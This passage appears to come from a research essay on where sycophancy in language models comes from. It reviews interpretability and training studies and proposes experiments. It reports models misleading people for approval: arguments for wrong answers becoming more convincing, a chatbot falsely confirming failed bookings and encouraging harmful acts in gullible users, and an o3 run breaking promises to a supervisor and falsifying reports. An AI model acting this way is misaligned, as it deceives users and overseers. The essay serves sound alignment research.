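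This is good evidence for the origin claim, because OLMo 3 had not yet had any preference training (though its web text may include the output of chatbots that had). It also shows that the finished model still responds to the old direction in much the same way. It doesn't show that the finished model uses that direction when it flatters on its own, because pushing a model along a direction can produce flattery even if the model normally produces it by another route.

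Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training only adjusts how strongly a model expresses traits formed in pretraining. They found that steering with the sycophantic vector had less effect after DPO than after SFT, and interpret this as suppression. But they measured how much steering raised the sycophancy score, and the score has less room to rise if it starts higher. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions slightly more often after DPO, so the smaller effect needn't mean that preference training made it less sycophantic.

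### A direction that later training seems to rebuild

In a July 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared prompts on which a misleading cue flipped the model's answer with prompts on which the model resisted the cue, rather than writing both answers themselves. In released models, the resulting directions distinguished the two groups on new datasets. Subtracting these directions restored 7–20% of the flipped answers, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

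Most of their base models flipped too rarely to provide such a comparison, so the team gave each base model the same prompts and tested whether its activations predicted which ones would flip the released model trained from it. They measured success by the probability of ranking a flipped prompt above a resisted one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Because some questions are harder than others, they subtracted the result for the same questions without the cue. Outside Qwen2.5, the remainder was only 0.01 to 0.09, whereas the released models' own directions beat guessing by 0.20 to 0.31. The cosine similarity between the base and released directions was only 0.04 to 0.10. Gupta and colleagues concluded that later training amplifies a weak signal three- to fivefold and changes its direction. In OLMo 2, most of the change had happened by the end of SFT, when the directions had a cosine similarity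 of 0.83 with the final ones.

These averages cover several kinds of cue. The base models' signal was much clearer, at 0.17, for the kind closest to sycophancy, in which the user suggests an answer.

The two studies also measure different things. A base model's activations may represent a sycophantic character without having much influence on the model's own answers. Later training could then connect that representation to a new kind of behaviour, which would be a form of co-option.

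### The same heads, newly active in chat

Three members of the July team, Gupta, Zhang and Jin, tested this more directly in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) and revised their view. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another, and reset a few heads to their output without the cue. In three of five released models, resetting eight heads reversed 69–92% of flips, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight.

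They then copied the base model's weights for these heads into the released model, replacing the weights that determine what each head attends to and what it outputs. If later training had built cue-following into those weights, this swap should have removed it, but the flip rate barely changed. The copied heads still received their input from the rest of the released model, so later training may have changed that input.

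Prompt format also explains much of the apparent difference between base and released models. Four of six base models could hardly answer questions laid out as a chat, but in plain text they answered properly and often followed cues. The July study used identical prompts for both kinds of model, so the weak signals it found in base models may partly reflect an unfamiliar format.

A small amount of training was enough to make the heads active in chat. The team fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. The resulting model flipped as often as one trained on the full Tülu 3 SFT mixture of 939,000 examples, and resetting the same eight heads reversed 54–73% of the flips. Cue-following in chat can therefore be a by-product of learning to act as an assistant, without any reward for agreement or examples of it.

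The last phase of training, in which a program checks the answers, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints before and after this phase moved each checkpoint 61–73% of the way to the other's response to suggested answers. Training thus strengthened existing machinery, as the exaptation thesis predicts, but raters had no part in this phase. The earlier checkpoint had already been through DPO, so the swap can't show what preference training contributed.

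### What the preference data favour

To address that question, Yang and colleagues ran samples from each training dataset through the model, averaged the activations over each response, and measured how far the result lay along the sycophancy direction. A measurement of zero matches the average for all the training data they scored.

| Measure | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, SFT responses | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
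| Average score, preferred responses | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| SFT examples seen per preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |
| Preferred minus rejected, final model's direction | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| Preferred minus rejected, base model's direction | +0.043 | +0.007 | +0.019 |

SFT and preference data scored similarly on average, but SFT data had 7 to 43 times as many examples and included the four highest-scoring datasets in every family. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy from SFT.

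Exposure is a reasonable measure for SFT, but not for preference training, which compares two responses. Preference training depends on the difference between them, so a quality they share has little effect, however common it is. The preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. In Tülu 3, the preferred responses scored barely above the average for all training data, but the rejected ones scored about 0.02 below it, so these pairs would still push the model towards the direction.

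The gap is therefore evidence for selection, even though the paper plays down the role of preference training. It corresponds to the positive covariance with reward that makes a trait spread. A direction taken from the final model might reflect whatever preference training had rewarded, which would make the evidence circular, but the base model's direction formed before that training and also shows a gap.

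However, the selection looks weak. In OLMo 3 the median gap was zero, and SmolLM3 had a larger gap, but its agreement with users' opinions didn't change during preference training. The preferred responses may also have differed in length, warmth or quality, in which case there was selection *of* this direction without selection *for* it. Most of these preferences also didn't come from people. Yang and colleagues did score 1,000 pairs of replies written by people on Reddit, where readers' votes determined which reply was preferred. The preferred reply scored higher in only about 52% of pairs, with an average gap of 0.006 to 0.010.

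The score is a doubtful measure of sycophancy. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring datasets consist of math word problems, such as one about a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report. At the layer used to score OLMo 3's data, adding the direction raised sycophancy by less than one point, though subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11 points. In Tülu 3, the dataset rankings from the base and final directions were almost unrelated. Comparing two responses to the same prompt is safer than comparing whole datasets because it removes differences in topic. The exposure argument is also weaker if 200 neutral examples are enough to make a base model follow cues in chat.

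### Agreement, praise and confidence

Even agreement doesn't depend on a single mechanism. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion. In Llama 3.1, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same whether the user named an option or described it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten. Several of the other heads encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it.

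This fits the finding that base models defer to a stated answer but mostly keep their answers under a bare challenge. The newer habit of backing down under a bare challenge may still use some older parts of the model. Gupta and colleagues reversed 44% of these retreats in Llama 3.1 and 75% in a small Gemma 2 model by resetting the cue-following heads.

The evidence is less direct for compliments. Blank and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vennemeyer and others in which sycophantic agreement and flattery have independent directions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes the components of sycophancy in that work as causally separable, so one can be changed without affecting another. A direction extracted from opinion questions could therefore fail to capture compliments such as "Great question" at all. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' vector comes from more varied text, but emotional validation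 was rare in that text.

None of these studies extracted a direction for confident wording. The closest is Gupta and colleagues' direction for how strongly a model favours its chosen answer, which needn't match how confidently it words that answer. Steering along that direction didn't reliably stop models from giving in to cues.

### What the reused parts are for

The heads that carry a user's stated answer have a fairly clear causal-role function, which is to bring that answer to the point where the model chooses its own. Their selected-effect function depends on why training kept or strengthened them. The heads could look the same whether raters rewarded agreement because users are often right, because agreement is pleasant, or because it left the raters with false beliefs.

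In one experiment, the useful and harmful effects of a user's suggestion were hard to separate. Gupta and colleagues cut a small Gemma 2 model's attention to the suggestion to a tenth of its normal level. This removed 75% of the added flips from wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from right ones. Even when the user began with "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", the model chose the user's option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without a suggestion. That looks more like indiscriminate use of whatever is in the prompt than a mechanism specialised for pleasing people.

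A secondary adaptation would change what activates the heads. After preference training, for instance, they might respond more strongly when the user seems attached to an answer, or when a rater would find the answer hard to check. A general increase in the heads' influence is weaker evidence of a new function, because any reward that correlates with agreement could produce it.

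## Evidence from experiments that train models for approval

Studies of a finished model's internals can show what its parts do, but seldom why training strengthened them. Training experiments are better suited to explaining why, because the experimenter chooses the reward and sees which habits grow. In most experiments so far, models learned to win approval. There is less evidence that they did so by misleading people, and the clearest case involves simulated users.

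### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

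For the reading task, the team tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

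Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for accurate judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
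|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points for reading and by 18.3 points for programming, which are relative increases of 59% and 62%. The paper writes the point increases as percentages. The acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings.

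The reading task offers some evidence that RLHF refined a habit the model already had. Even before RLHF, the model invented quotations and statistics to support its answers, but evaluators sometimes found them irrelevant or nonsensical. It also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence fitted the answer and the arguments were more consistent. In Gould and Vrba's terms, these improvements look like secondary adaptations. In the programming task, wrong programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. Wen and colleagues didn't count compliments or confident phrases, so their results apply to "certainly" only by analogy.

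They also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for truly correct answers. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the models became misleading because the flawed rewards missed their errors. But a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how an argument is worded, and on the reading task, the resulting explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often answered "unsure". The control removed any reward for good style as well as any reward for misleading people, so it can't show which of the two had made the arguments persuasive.

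### What the reward model and the trained model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found a serious problem with the reading task. During RLHF, both reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

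The code cut each passage the model saw in training from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model could rarely work out the right answer, so arguing persuasively was almost the only way to raise its score. In their reproduction of the original setup, RLHF produced models that chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

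They then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

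Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. Real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model without access to the passage approximates their judgment. They had not instructed the models to deceive or deliberately rewarded deception, and they said truncating text is common in reinforcement learning software. They still regard the deception as unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

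The reply is a reasonable defense of cutting the passage for the reward model, since a rater may well judge an argument without reading its source. It doesn't justify cutting the passage for the model in training, because doing so doesn't imitate any limitation of raters and removes the model's main alternative to persuasion. Even for the reward model the imitation is rough, because human judges in the earlier work the experiment drew on had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

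Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, which would be needed to show whether a model that is right 72% of the time makes its remaining errors more convincing. They also didn't retrain models with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. For programming, they found that the code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They think these flaws probably explain less of the programming result.

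The reading results still show selection for approval, since training made arguments more acceptable to a reward model and, in turn, to people. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF selects for misleading behavior, because the model had so little chance to succeed honestly.

### Users who cannot see the failure

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a chatbot always had an honest option. The team started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a safety-trained model, and used language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. They updated the chatbot with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only unpaired examples of good and bad responses, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process.

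In one setting, a user asks for a restaurant table or a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The simulated user tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In one example, it announced "fantastic news" and confirmed a table for an anniversary dinner, although the system had told it not to give false information after an error.

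Of these experiments, the booking example gives the best evidence that training selects for misleading users. The user has no false belief about the booking until the chatbot creates one, and the good rating depends on that belief. The cheerful wording is less clearly deceptive, because the experiment didn't compare a cheerful lie with a plain one. Simulated users might like cheerfulness whether or not the news is true.

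Other settings give clearer evidence that training selected for approval than that it selected for misleading users. When users described a strong wish to take drugs or commit theft, the simulated raters rewarded support, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. These users may have wanted encouragement. In another setting, users were undecided about a harmful action, such as skipping medication after a transplant. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. This is closer to misleading users, though the ratings also depended on how the action turned out.

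In most of these settings, the starting model rarely behaved badly, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds. This fits the mathematical point that repeated rounds can amplify a rare behavior.

The team then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see notes about each user's character, which described gameable users with words such as "gullible". Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others sensible advice. For example, it told a chef with an independent character to look for the causes of his anger, but told a gullible chef with the same problem that his staff and family were to blame.

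Training has tailored the flattery to the people who reward it, so this change is a good candidate for secondary adaptation. It isn't evidence of how many real people are gameable, because the experimenters' prompts determined how the gameable users would respond.

In one attempt to prevent the behaviour, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped falsely claiming success but started discouraging users from booking, for instance by warning someone that subtitles at a film festival might be tiring. Both tactics avoid the bad rating that comes with admitting failure. Training had selected for that effect, which different words could produce.

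Standard tests missed much of the change. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues often barely moved after training, and they looked the same as before when only 2% of users were gameable. The tests researchers have used to compare checkpoints could also miss flattery that appears only with susceptible users.

### Approval from ChatGPT's users

Real users' feedback seems to have had a similar, milder effect on ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, to which the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary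 reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This case supports selection for approval, but the approval came from users rather than paid raters, and the main reward had apparently worked against sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI described no training run that varied only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also did not say how flattering the model was before preference training, so the case cannot show whether the flattery came from pretraining.

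User approval then influenced which model OpenAI released. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update, while some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. If they liked the model because it flattered them, this was selection among whole models, which counts even under the strictest theory of function. OpenAI reversed its decision within days by withdrawing the update.

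It is harder to tell whether the flattery won approval by misleading users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users may have believed the praise at first, or just enjoyed it until they tired of it, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish these cases.

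### Sycophancy without a preference for it

In both of those cases, the feedback favoured agreeable responses. Blank and colleagues found that preference training can increase sycophancy even when the preferred responses are no more agreeable than the rejected ones.

The experimenters had already found that OLMo 3 gave way to challenges much more often after DPO, and they traced most of the increase to one half of its preference data. In that half, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate of giving way from 12% to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

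The data contained almost nothing resembling the model's habit of abandoning correct answers when challenged. In the full dataset of about 260,000 examples, only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact, and the model gave in to a false correction in none of them. A language model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, the labels favoured that response just 10.6% of the time. On these prompts, the labels discouraged agreement with falsehoods, yet the model still learned the habit.

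The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If one model C writes all the preferred responses and another model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each model would write response y. This rewards anything typical of C and untypical of R, including behaviour that never appears in the data. Qwen3-32B gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so giving way carries an implicit reward of about ln 22.5, or 3.1. Swapping the labels makes it −3.1. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers, and this logarithm accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave way.

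Further tests showed that many pairs each contributed a little to the effect. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce sycophancy, whereas about 75,000 random pairs from the large-and-tiny half reproduced the full effect. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast with the rejected responses matters.

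Sycophancy can rise after preference training even when no rater preferred it, consciously or unconsciously, so a model's sycophancy is weaker evidence that raters like sycophancy. In that case, there would be selection *of* sycophancy without selection *for* it, and this phase of training would not give sycophancy the function of pleasing or misleading anyone.

Human raters could have the same effect without being susceptible to flattery. More capable models tend to write better responses, and in Blank and colleagues' tests they also often gave in more. Raters who compared responses from several models and chose only on quality could therefore pass on the habit of giving in. This is an extrapolation, because humans did not label these pairs, and it applies less to Ouyang and colleagues' original procedure, in which most responses came from a single model.

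The finding may also help explain why Yang and colleagues saw little effect of preference training on most measures. Tülu 3's preference data come from a mix of models. When Blank and colleagues had the large and tiny Qwen models rewrite the responses in that data, DPO more than doubled the rate of giving way. Human choices add other pressures, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found vary with the kind of claim and how the data were collected. All of Blank and colleagues' results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, and they concern agreement rather than praise.

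### Serving the grader

A model could also act on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, instead of following fixed habits such as giving compliments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

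One experiment trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. At a late checkpoint, the copy whose grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the copies also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

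The team found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and even a fictional EU law. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to all the documents.

The study is good evidence of selection for approval, with an automated grader in place of a rater. The model does deceive, but it deceives the supervisor rather than the grader that gives the reward, so this isn't evidence of selection for misleading raters. The study also doesn't test for inherited rhetoric, because it compares stages of reinforcement learning and measures promises and code rather than praise.

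The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the similar test on Olmo 3 found no such rise. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model might reason about graders when coding but follow simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary chat. To test this for flattery, experimenters could use their method to train one copy of a chat model on documents describing raters who dislike opening compliments and users who enjoy them, and another copy on documents describing the reverse. If both copies said "Great question" equally often, the phrase would probably be a fixed habit.

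### Whether the listener already knows

A model that misleads on purpose should have less reason to do so when its listener already knows the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested this on two released models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, without training them further. In the scenario, a trading system called Alpha has acted on an illegal tip, and someone asks whether it received non-public information. Depending on the version, the manager who will read the answer either knows only what Alpha reports or has already heard about the tip.

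Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before any answer was sampled. This matters because sampling can produce a falsehood that the model ranks below the truth. When no money was at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't know. But the effect depended heavily on the question's framing. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively framed questions, and only 8 points and 1 point for negatively framed ones.

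So the models' choices depend partly on whether a false answer could mislead its reader. That is some evidence of deception in the stricter sense, which requires a suitable mechanism inside the model. But it doesn't show that training selected for misleading the reader. People in human stories hide facts from those who don't already know them, and a good text predictor would learn this pattern without feedback from raters. The models could therefore have inherited the strategy from pretraining.

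Another of Shkolnikov's experiments makes it look less likely that the model devised its own strategy, though it doesn't rule that out. Giving the model a motive to hide the tip had much less effect than also telling it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that the origin of any strategy the prompt doesn't supply remains unknown. Running the test about the manager's knowledge on a base model and its later checkpoints would show whether sensitivity to that knowledge predates preference training.

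### The experiment still missing

To test whether a phrase spreads because it misleads raters, researchers would need to vary only whether the raters know the truth, train a model on each group's choices, and compare how the models talk. Some existing work comes close. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically how, when raters see only part of what happened, RLHF can reward a system for making its performance look better than it is. *RLHS* (2025) compares feedback given straight after a conversation with feedback given once a simulated user has acted on the advice and seen the result. Seeing the result changes what the evaluator knows, but it also gives them a good or bad outcome to react to. Chandna and colleagues' runs with and without the passages differ both in what the reward model could check and in what the trained model could read.

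A cleaner experiment could start from a base model trained on text that predates chatbots and fine-tuned on human-written answers. The experimenters would first measure how often it uses "certainly" in right and wrong answers, and how often it compliments good and poor questions. They would then randomly assign raters to two groups. One group would receive the verified answer, an independent assessment of the question, and a note of how often the model gives the same compliment to poor questions. The other would receive equally long notes that don't help. Both groups would say which response they prefer, because asking which is correct would turn the task into a test of knowledge.

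The same model should write both responses in each pair, to avoid the kind of transfer that Blank and colleagues found. The responses should differ only in the phrase and give the same answer, which should be right in some pairs and wrong in others. Otherwise "certainly" could spread just because it accompanies correct answers.

Each group's choices would train a separate reward model, which must receive the same notes as its raters. Without the notes, a reward model trained on informed choices would have to infer which answers were wrong, and might learn only the raters' average preference for confident wording. The language models would receive no notes in either condition. Training a third copy of the language model on randomly assigned preferences would show how much its wording drifts without a consistent reward.

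Suppose "certainly" appears in 20% of wrong answers before training, and in the same share after training on random preferences. If it rises to 80% with uninformed raters and 35% with informed ones, then 45 points of the 60-point rise depend on what the uninformed raters didn't know, and the other 15 probably reflect a liking for the style. If it rises to 80% with both groups, raters reward the word for reasons other than being misled. If it stays at 20% with both, training didn't select for the word.

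Raters should also estimate the chance that each answer is correct, both before and after reading the responses. The change in their estimates would show whether the phrase created or strengthened a false belief.

A trial run could be done cheaply with simulated users instead of human raters. The code for Williams and colleagues' booking task is public, and it could be changed so that half the simulated users see the error message that the chatbot receives. Those users should then not reward the lie about the booking. It would be more interesting to measure whether the cheerful wording still spreads among chatbots that report the failure honestly.
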